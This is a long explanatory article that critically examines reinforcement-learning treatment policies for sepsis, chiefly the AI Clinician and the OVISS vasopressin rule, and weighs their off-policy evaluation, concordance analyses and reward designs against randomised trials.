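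The article does not explain how the 98% was calculated, and the study could not have measured it. To judge one decision better than another, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. The records contain only one outcome per patient, after about 14 decisions, under the treatments that doctors gave. WIS estimates an average for a whole policy, so it cannot be used to compare individual decisions.

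A figure like 98% is easy to get when the same model is used to derive and evaluate a policy. Policy iteration picks the treatment with the highest value in the model for every state, so by that model's estimates the policy will match or beat the doctors in virtually every state. This holds however wrong the model may be about real patients, including when it was learned from confounded data.

The article quotes Aldo Faisal, a senior member of the team, as saying that patients had a better chance of survival when the doctor's decision matched the system's. This accurately describes the concordance analysis, but readers could easily take it to mean that following the system had helped those patients.

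### Jeter and colleagues look at individual recommendations

A few months later, Jeter, Josef and colleagues at Emory University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a detailed criticism of the study, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They began with one of the original paper's plots, in which a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors' policy across most of the 500 models.

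One group of critics asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 but did not have it when they did their analysis, so they rebuilt the method from its description. Their version differed in important ways, using 1-hour steps instead of 4-hour ones and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. These patients were much sicker than those in the original study, with 40% mortality. The best learned policy had a value of about 40, which the critics equated with roughly 30% mortality.

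They then compared its recommendations with the treatment one patient had received. Between about hour 20 and hour 35 of the stay, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mm Hg, but the learned policy advised no treatment. So a policy with a high score could still give advice that most intensive-care doctors would consider dangerous.

Jeter and colleagues blamed the 4-hour steps for some of this. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record may then show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure do well on the drug. Jeter and colleagues also objected to a reward based only on survival, because it does not directly reward the algorithm for learning that vasopressors raise blood pressure.

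They also found a mismatch between the two databases. In the Boston data, patients who received about 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy recommended had nearly double the mortality. In the eRI data, the same shortfall had no visible effect. If the policy had found the right fluid dose, one would expect underdosing to harm patients in both databases.

### The reply

The original team, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They argued that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a different group of patients, so their results could not show whether the AI Clinician was reproducible. They also argued that restricting the data to patients who received both treatments removed one of the hardest decisions in sepsis, when to start treatment. By then the team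 had put its code on a public website.

Those objections are fair, because the untreated patient shows that the method can go wrong but not how often the published policy does. Komorowski and colleagues added that the case was unusual, since the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

They also defended the reward well, arguing that 90-day survival was the right target because it is what matters to patients. Several trials had found that improving a short-term measurement, such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen level, could lead to worse survival. They said that giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure was intentional, as part of a different strategy in which more patients receive a low dose and less fluid is given overall. They cited a 2019 randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor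 treatment improved control of shock, although control of shock is a surrogate outcome.

Their defence of the score is weaker. They accepted that WIS overrates a policy of "no treatment", but argued that this bias could not be inflating the AI Clinician's score because the AI Clinician, unlike a no-treatment policy, recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

A policy can be scored on an unusual group of patients even if it does not resemble "no treatment". The few patients whose treatment matched the policy that Gottesman and colleagues learned, which used the same grid of doses and number of states, had unusually short stays. Jeter and colleagues also wrote, inaccurately, that the method favours patients with good outcomes. The weights do not depend on the outcome, but they favour patients with short stays and common treatments, who tend to be less ill.

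To show that their model of sepsis was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays with it under the doctors' own policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average length of stay also matched. This is a useful check on the code and the division into states, but it cannot confirm the model's predictions for a different policy, because the team built the model from the same doctors' decisions that the simulation reproduced.

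They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time, and offered this as evidence that the policy avoids rare treatments. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

The team conceded an important flaw in the concordance analysis. They had averaged the dose gap over each stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than the AI recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. When they added up the absolute gaps instead, the plot looked different.

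Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and repeated that it would need prospective testing. This was much more cautious than the university's 98% claim. The 2018 paper had also called for clinical trials, but its abstract described the policy's value as reliably higher than that of human clinicians.

### Bad policies produce the same curve

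Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had already examined plots of mortality against the gap between doctors' doses and a policy's recommended doses. The plot for their own learned policy had the familiar U shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. They also got a U shape for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

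This happens because of how doctors dose these drugs. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so three of the four nonzero levels in the grid lie close to zero on the scale of the plot. If a very sick patient is on 1.0 microgram of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, the gap is 0.96 for a policy that recommends 0.04 and 1.0 for a policy that recommends nothing. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the gap is close to the dose the doctor gave. Since doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, mortality rises with the gap under almost any policy.

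The AI Clinician used the same kind of dose levels and the same kind of plot, so its concordance result would be expected whether or not the policy was good. The eRI plot covers nearly 80,000 patients, but a larger sample only makes the same misleading curve more precise. Gottesman and colleagues advised against using such plots to judge a policy.

They also found that limiting the treatments an algorithm can choose can distort its policy. When they trained an algorithm that could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared once they let it choose fluids and vasopressors too. The AI Clinician can choose only fluids and vasopressors, so part of its preference for vasopressors could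 come from the same kind of limit.

The group argued that it would be unethical to leave hospital records unused. They recommended that teams stay close to what doctors already do, ask clinicians whether the data contain the information that guides current practice, check effective sample sizes and look for the features that drive a policy's choices. In their view, the realistic aim is to find the best of the decisions doctors already make, since researchers cannot use records to identify an excellent treatment that nobody has tried. Several members of the group then published guidelines for RL in health care in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019, and Komorowski and colleagues referred to these guidelines in their reply.

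The AI Clinician meets these recommendations only in part. Its designers removed rare transitions, but the main text of the 2018 paper gives no effective sample size.

### Patients whose treatment doctors withdrew

The patient whom Jeter and colleagues singled out may illustrate another problem with intensive-care records. Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because the patient has recovered, and sometimes because the patient is dying and the family and doctors have agreed to give comfort care only. Both appear in the records as a falling dose. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies this as a confounder that the data do not label. It cites studies in which 0% to 84% of intensive-care deaths followed the withdrawal of life support.

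In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients by removing anyone who had received a vasopressor, was off it by the end of the data collection period, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule misses patients who died later and patients whose doctors decided never to start the drug. An algorithm trained on the remaining patients could treat a decision to let someone die as ordinary management of low blood pressure.

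### Counting hazardous decisions

Members of the original team worked with safety engineers at the University of York to test the AI Clinician's safety. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four decisions that most doctors would consider hazardous and counted how often the doctors and the policy made them across 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. The study did not test whether the policy saves lives.

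| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, although blood pressure is very low | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, although blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, although blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 356 (about 54%) |
| Maximum fluid, although blood pressure is normal and the patient already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

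Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The team used it to roughly estimate how much fluid a patient had in their body, but acknowledged that it is a poor indicator.

Doctors made the four hazardous decisions 21,489 times in total, and the AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times, a relative reduction of 6%. The AI Clinician did better than the doctors in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

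The researchers then retrained the system with Q-learning, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor in the records had made one of these decisions. The new policy recommended hazardous decisions 18,929 times, 12% less often than the doctors made them. The rate per 1,000 decisions was about 19 for the retrained policy, 20 for the original and 22 for the doctors.

The differences are small, and not all of the doctors' hazardous decisions were mistakes. Nearly three quarters involved untreated low blood pressure. Those patients tended to have lower organ-failure scores and lower lactate, which suggests that doctors deliberately tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite the exclusions. A doctor may even want high blood pressure, for example after a bleed around the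 brain. Such cases raise the doctors' count of hazardous decisions, so a policy could have a lower count without being safer.

The method has other limits. The researchers checked the policy's recommendations in situations that the doctors' care had produced. If the policy had treated these patients from the start, with less fluid and more vasopressor, it would have faced different situations, perhaps more or fewer of them dangerous. The researchers also tested the retrained policy on its training data, where one would expect penalizing certain decisions to make those decisions rarer. Their statistical test treats each decision as independent, although one patient contributes many decisions, so the p-values are probably too small.

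Festor and colleagues also scored the policies by off-policy evaluation. The doctors scored 0, the original policy 99.5 and the retrained one 90. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, a score of 0 would mean that about half of the patients died under the doctors, and 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died under the original policy. Neither is believable for a database in which about a fifth of patients with sepsis die within 90 days. The researchers concluded that retraining had improved safety without hurting performance, but these scores are too implausible to show that performance held up. They also said that their approach was not sufficient by itself and that staff needed to test the tool at the bedside.

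The study is still useful because a hospital can read, dispute and add to the list of hazards, and the count does not depend on importance weights. The method can catch a policy that gives obviously dangerous advice. Festor and colleagues chose not to estimate the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions, so the study does not establish whether patients would live longer under the policy.

### Later work on the same records

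Many groups have since trained new algorithms on the AI Clinician's sepsis problem. According to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), researchers have consistently used the same data and problem definition, though most now describe patients with continuous measurements instead of 750 groups. One such paper is *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*. As in 2018, the comparison is with recorded care, not with doctors treating the same patients at the same time.

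The shared benchmark has not produced a stable ranking of algorithms. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, which found that an algorithm's performance could vary significantly with the evaluation metric and the definition of states, actions and rewards. Random policies sometimes scored better than the RL algorithms. A team that tries several setups and reports the best could therefore show an improvement over doctors without having found a better treatment. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating the output of most such algorithms as hypotheses to test, not as treatment instructions.

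A November 2026 study, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, uses a more careful evaluation. The researchers had language models choose among the same 25 dose combinations, using 4,993 Boston stays and a separate group of patients from the intensive care unit of Peking University Third Hospital. The 2018 team relied on WIS, but this study scored each policy with both a doubly robust estimator and FQE. These two methods tend to fail for different reasons, so the researchers consider agreement between them more informative than either score alone.

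They chose the FQE models that predicted best on a separate validation set before scoring the test patients. Their policies assign a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations instead of selecting one.

The 2018 abstract presented a higher score as evidence that the AI Clinician chose better treatments than doctors. The 2026 researchers instead report estimates for the recorded patients and look for agreement between two methods, although the methods' design partly produces that agreement. Their main data also come from the same hospital as the 2018 study's, and the most recent of those patients were treated in 2012.

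## The vasopressin study: a learned rule set beside randomised trials of the same drug

The AI Clinician set the doses of two treatments at once, which makes its advice hard to compare with any existing trial. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later trained a rule for a single decision, when to add vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. The study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), appeared in *JAMA*. Doctors had already studied vasopressin in randomised trials.

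Doctors have little to guide them on when to add vasopressin. The 2021 sepsis guideline suggests adding it once the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that this range comes from expert practice, not randomised trials.

### One decision an hour

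The team learned the rule from 3,608 patients treated at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023, and set aside another 628 from the same hospitals for testing. The main test used 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Of these, 6,251 came from a Pennsylvania hospital system, 3,056 from the Boston hospital whose earlier records were used to train the AI Clinician, and 910 from a database covering 208 hospitals. About 41% of the 10,217 patients died in hospital.

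The records start one hour after the onset of shock and run in hourly steps until the patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, leaves intensive care or reaches hour 120. At each step, the state is 14 measurements plus fixed facts such as age and weight, and the action is to start vasopressin or not. The rule doesn't cover the dose or when to stop.

The reward mixes survival with short-term measurements. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal by intensive-care clinicians, lists the points:

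| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the final hour | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Organ-failure score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg recovers to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

Oddly, these weights give the same 24 survival points, before discounting, to a patient who leaves intensive care in good health after 24 hours and to one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20). Three hours in which everything improves earn 21 points, more than the 20 subtracted for a death. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, raise the same concern, that small repeated rewards can add up to outweigh the penalty for dying.

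Discounting shrinks that penalty further. Each step is only an hour long, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the 20-point penalty for a death at hour 120 is worth about 6 points at the first hour (20 × 0.99¹²⁰), though Murray and colleagues describe this factor as strongly favouring long-term outcomes.

The way the reward is defined also almost guarantees that it favours vasopressin. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can lower the norepinephrine dose, which earns a point. The organ-failure score includes that dose, so lowering it can earn three more. A policy could earn these points for every patient without preventing any deaths.

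### More patients, and slightly earlier

In the external data, the rule recommended vasopressin for nearly three times as many patients as doctors gave it to.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median organ-failure score at the start | 9 | 7 |
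| Median lactate at the start | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

Going by the medians, the 70 kg man with pneumonia would start vasopressin at about 14 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute under the rule and about 26 under the doctors. The one-hour difference in timing is harder to interpret because the two medians describe different groups of patients. In the Boston data, the rule's median start was an hour later than the doctors'. The larger change is in how many patients get vasopressin, which doctors gave to 3,186 and the rule would have given to 8,884.

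By WIS, the rule's estimated reward exceeded the doctors' by 31 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 held-back California patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). A gain of 31 points cannot be converted into lives saved, because preventing every death in the external data would remove only about 8 penalty points per patient on the scale above. Most of the gain would have to come from the hourly rewards.

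Few patients received the care that the rule recommends. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 (14%). If all the published counts refer to the same external patients, care also matched the rule for about 500 others, because the rule never recommended the drug and doctors never gave it. Care would then have followed the rule from beginning to end for roughly 850 of 10,217 patients (8%). The main article gives no effective sample size.

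### What the odds ratio for agreement measures

The result that drew most attention came from a concordance analysis. For each hour of each stay, Kalimouttou and colleagues marked whether the doctor's choice matched the rule's. They then fitted a pooled logistic regression to all the patient-hours to estimate how the odds of dying in hospital varied with agreement. The AI Clinician's concordance analysis had instead plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose the model recommended.

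The study used inverse probability weighting to adjust for illness severity. As in importance sampling, patients count for more the less likely their treatment was, given their recorded measurements. But here the weights balance the two groups that the regression compares, so that both have the same mix of recorded lactate levels, blood pressures and so on, as they would in a randomised trial. The weighting does not ensure that the groups are alike in anything the hospital did not record.

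Agreement with the learned rules was associated with lower odds of death (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). There was no difference in the need for mechanical ventilation. The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, were lower (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). About 1,900 of the external patients received that therapy, which is too few for such a narrow interval, so the analysis may have counted the same patients many times.

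An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower a mortality of 41% to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients. But the analysis compared hours in which doctors happened to agree with the rule with hours in which they did not, rather than hospitals that used the rule with hospitals that didn't. Usual care already includes many hours of both kinds, and a hospital that introduced the software would not get full agreement, since doctors could overrule it. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching the patient more closely, as Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge.

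A small study of a different rule shows how easily agreement with a rule can be associated with survival. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. After adjustment for severity, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from it. The OVISS rule recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, so more than half of its recommended starts would probably have broken this protocol.

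The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated according to the protocol never got vasopressin, because their norepinephrine never reached 0.25. They counted as correctly treated largely because they were less ill. Of the 57 patients not treated according to the protocol, 38 had reached that dose without getting the drug. Adjustment can reduce this kind of imbalance, but de Nadal warns that confounding may remain and that the study cannot show cause and effect.

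### What the checks could rule out

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran more checks on their result than most studies of this kind do. One was the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain an association by itself. For a relative risk RR above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

When death is common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted. The formula then gives 1.46, the value in the article. Earlier treatment of the infection could explain the entire result if patients treated sooner were 1.46 times as likely to get care that matched the rule, and the other patients were 1.46 times as likely to die. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically non-significant.

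Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have an effect of that size. The data did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues name antibiotics as another missing confounder. An E-value also does not account for errors other than confounding. Murray and colleagues doubt, for instance, that researchers can reliably identify septic shock in two of the three external databases.

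Falsification tests check for associations that should not exist. One tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can expose some errors in the code or the weighting, but it is very unlikely to detect the main worry, hidden severity. Sicker patients are more likely to die, but their severity should not affect whether they die in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour.

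The other test replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one, starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with that rule was not significantly associated with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). So the method avoids a fault that Gottesman and colleagues had found in the older plots, which could make agreement with even an arbitrary rule look beneficial.

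The team also repeated the analysis in restricted groups. The result was similar among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it. Because all of them got the drug, this comparison excludes patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable for it. The comparison still does not explain why a doctor started the drug at one hour rather than another.

Adding hospital-level variables changed the odds ratio in the Pennsylvania data to 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. Kalimouttou and colleagues call this consistent with the main result, though the association is no longer statistically significant.

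The result was less stable when the design of the RL problem changed, even though the patients and the drug were the same. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the results were not statistically significant. None of these alternatives is obviously worse than the original. A poorly chosen reward could hide a real benefit, but a doctor has no independent reason to trust the one set of choices that produced a clear result.

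### VASST and VANISH

Randomised trials of vasopressin show a smaller effect, if any. The Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST) randomised 778 patients at 27 centres in Canada, Australia and the United States. According to Critical Care Reviews, patients had already needed norepinephrine for at least six hours, and received either low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine, without their doctors knowing which.

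Vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine but did not reduce overall mortality, according to the review *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. Among less severely ill patients, who needed less than 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those given norepinephrine (p = 0.05). For a 70 kg man, 15 µg a minute is about 0.21 µg/kg/min, very close to the median norepinephrine dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin.

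Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup as support for starting early. But the test of whether vasopressin worked differently in mild and severe shock gave p = 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. The dose also reflects how ill a patient is, and VASST did not randomise patients to early or late treatment. According to NEJM Clinician, patients in the trial began the study drug an average of 11.9 hours after they met the entry criteria. Under the learned rule, the median was 4 hours after the onset of shock.

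VANISH, a British trial with 409 patients, compared early vasopressin with norepinephrine and came closer to the OVISS rule's timing. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, below the OVISS rule's 0.20. Fewer patients on vasopressin needed kidney replacement therapy, but the trial did not find lower mortality or more days free of kidney failure, its main outcome. Zhang and colleagues note that it could not exclude a clinically important effect on the kidneys.

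Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. OVISS's odds ratio corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.9, which is inside that interval, towards the favourable end. The trials therefore don't contradict OVISS, but they give no reason to expect a benefit as large as the one it reports. VASST and VANISH also tested a different decision, whether vasopressin is better than norepinephrine alone, while OVISS examined when to add it for a particular patient.

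### Personal tailoring or simply starting early

Any benefit from a rule that treats 87% of patients, half of them within four hours, may come simply from giving most patients vasopressin early, which a hospital could do without software. The learned rule would improve on that only if it also picked the right hour for each patient, or the right patients to leave out.

The middle half of the rule set's recommended vasopressin starts fell between 1 and 8 hours after onset, at norepinephrine doses from 0.08 to 0.45 µg/kg/min. Its recommendations depended most on the time since onset, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, all of which doctors already watch.

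Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the learned rule with simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min or when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. Treatment that agreed with each simple rule was associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' own decisions. But 0.7 µg/kg/min is nearly twice the median dose at which doctors started vasopressin, so that rule mostly means starting later than in usual care. Murray and colleagues suggest fairer comparisons, including starting when norepinephrine exceeds 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours after shock begins.

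Two of the study's analyses give conflicting evidence on whether tailoring treatment helps. Starting everyone at two hours showed no benefit, which suggests that early treatment alone does not explain the association. But among patients whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours, agreement with the rule made no detectable difference. If the exact hour mattered, it should have mattered in this group too, although a real effect is harder to detect in a smaller group.

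Zhang and colleagues used a different method to analyse patients from two of OVISS's three external databases. They imitated a randomised trial of whether to add vasopressin within three hours, fixing the entry criteria, starting time and follow-up period in advance. In the Boston records, 53.8% of patients who got early vasopressin died, compared with 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. The vasopressin group was sicker from the start, with more than twice the median norepinephrine dose.

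Adjustment reduced the difference to 1.6 percentage points higher mortality with vasopressin, with an interval from 7.8 points lower to 5.5 points higher. The other database had too few patients for a useful estimate. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar study by another group that found lower mortality when doctors started vasopressin within six hours, so analyses of old records have not settled the question.

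"Start early" is easy to test in an ordinary trial, and one health system did so. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between two policies, with the starting order set at random. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one policy and 0.4 under the other. Doctors could depart from either. The OVISS rule's median of 0.20 falls between the two thresholds, and the higher one is close to the 0.37 at which doctors in the OVISS data typically started.

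The researchers expected about 2,050 patients and planned for a fall in 28-day mortality from 33% to 27.6%, about the benefit one might infer from OVISS. In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported that a study of 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals had found no benefit from earlier vasopressin. The hospital count matches VASSPR, so these are probably its results. A month later, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality.

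This weakens the simplest explanation of the OVISS result, that more patients should get vasopressin sooner, but it does not test the learned rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and time. Some patients in the early group may have started sooner than they would have under the rule, and about 30% of the expected participants would never have needed enough norepinephrine to reach either threshold. Still, a claim that the rule saves lives now has to rest on the benefit of tailoring treatment to each patient, for which OVISS offers the least evidence.

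### How clinicians received it, and what followed

Most published appraisals treated OVISS as a reason for further study. Lesnick, reviewing it for emergency doctors, found it interesting but not practice-changing. Reviewers at The Bottom Line were generally enthusiastic about testing such a system with a human checking its decisions, but recommended updating the algorithm first. The OVISS team had used a method that did not penalise treatments doctors had never given to patients in a similar state, although pessimistic methods, which do, were available. The reviewers also wanted to know how accurately the model of doctors' behaviour predicted their choices, and how many extreme weights the team had capped.

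Other doctors took it as support for early treatment. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS did not show RL to be better than clinicians at these decisions, but did show better outcomes with earlier vasopressin. An observational study cannot establish that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes, and the 2026 trial report is evidence against that claim.

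Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that bedside use would require randomised trials. But their senior author, Romain Pirracchio, said in HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* (2025) that the results showed that an individualised rule "can improve the outcome of patients with septic shock".

Further vasopressin trials are planned, but they test fixed strategies. MedPath's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a 300-patient pilot that uses decision-support software to compare starting vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah describes a placebo-controlled trial of 120 patients in Marseille, expected to finish in 2028. Its main outcome is the organ-failure score after 48 hours, which may improve simply because vasopressin replaces some of the norepinephrine.

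HospiMedica also reported in December 2025 that the OVISS researchers planned to start using the model in clinical settings and then expand nationally through a clinical AI platform. The report that starting vasopressin earlier had shown no benefit came ten months later.

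## Checks on the retrospective results: errors that make a policy look better than it is

Kalimouttou and colleagues got a weaker result when they changed the discount factor, the length of the time step or the reward. Other researchers have studied such choices more widely, by varying one part of a study at a time or by testing methods on simulated patients whose true outcomes they know. Some of the problems they found are matters of judgement, but one is a clear mistake about the order of events.

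### Pairing a treatment with its own effects

Suppose the man with pneumonia has a mean arterial pressure of 52 mm Hg at noon. At 13:30 his doctor starts norepinephrine, and his pressure rises to 70. In 4-hour windows, his record might look like this:

| Window | Average pressure | Treatment during the window |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00–12:00 | 58 | None |
| 12:00–16:00 | 63 | Norepinephrine, from 13:30 |
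| 16:00–20:00 | 70 | Norepinephrine |

At noon, bedside software has data only up to noon and must recommend treatment for the next four hours. The correct training example therefore pairs the state from 8:00–12:00 with the treatment from 12:00–16:00, which gives a pressure of 58 followed by norepinephrine. If a team takes both from the 12:00–16:00 row, the pressure is 63, an average that includes two and a half hours of recovery on the drug. The algorithm is then trained as if the doctor had known part of the drug's effect before choosing it.

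Suppose, for example, that 200 patients have low blood pressure and a randomly chosen half get a drug, so there is no confounding. Pressure recovers within the window in 80% of those who get the drug and 20% of those who don't. Among patients whose pressure recovers, 10% die, compared with 30% of the rest.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure recovered | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
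| Pressure still low | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 14 | 100 | 26 |

The drug prevents 12 deaths per 100 patients. If the state is measured before treatment, all 200 patients start in the same state, and the records show the benefit correctly. If the state is measured at the end of the window, the algorithm compares patients within each row, where mortality is the same with and without the drug. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) would both estimate 20% mortality for "always treat" and "never treat", making "never treat" look better than it is by 6 deaths per 100 patients. More records would not correct this error, and neither would a separate test set with the same pairing.

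A team can fix this error without new data by pairing each state with the treatment given in the next window.

The same kind of leak can come from a single variable. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues removed a feature called "input 4-hourly" from the AI Clinician's list of patient measurements because it was part of the action. With that feature included, an algorithm can partly infer the doctor's choice from data that should precede it.

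### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Jeter and colleagues had criticized the AI Clinician's 4-hour steps for obscuring the order of events. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They paired each state with the treatment in the next window and used the same learning method for every step size.

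Policies with time steps of different lengths are hard to compare because each would normally be tested on its own version of the data. Sun and Tang converted recommendations from one step length to another. For example, they repeated an 8-hour recommendation in each of the eight hours, and held an hourly recommendation constant when they scored it on longer windows. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation, so a score can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors scored 94.1.

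| Policy's step | Score on 1-hour data | Effective sample size | Score on 4-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies performed best and most stably overall, but the evidence for this is weak. On 4-hour data the policies are practically tied, and all their confidence intervals include the doctors' score. On 1-hour data the 4-hour policy has the highest score, but that score is based on the equivalent of 26 patients from a test set of about 2,760. The FQE results don't establish which policy is best, because several of the published intervals don't contain their own estimates. For the hourly policy on hourly data, the estimate is 94.4 and the interval runs from 94.7 to 94.9,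 which suggests a mistake in the calculation.

Shorter steps also make a policy harder to score, because a patient has eight times as many hourly decisions as 8-hour ones, which gives the doctors and the policy more chances to disagree. The hourly policy's effective sample size was 341 on 8-hour data and 48 on 1-hour data. A team that shortens the step to get the order of events right may therefore have too few matching records to score the policy. Keeping the long step is no safer, since *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports that standard retrospective evaluation cannot detect the resulting fragility when the test data have the same artificial schedule.

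### Severity hidden in the reward

The stroke policy that Rhee scored looked better than the doctors partly because the reward reflected how ill patients were on arrival. In the full study, Rhee trained five families of algorithm, including conservative Q-learning and plain imitation of the doctors, and tried 14 reward designs. When all five were given the same reward, none showed an improvement over the doctors, and one scored worse.

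Rhee then took one configuration of conservative Q-learning and changed only the reward. A corrected reward leaves out the part that could be predicted from each patient's condition on arrival. Of the 44,894 patients, 35,744 had follow-up at one year.

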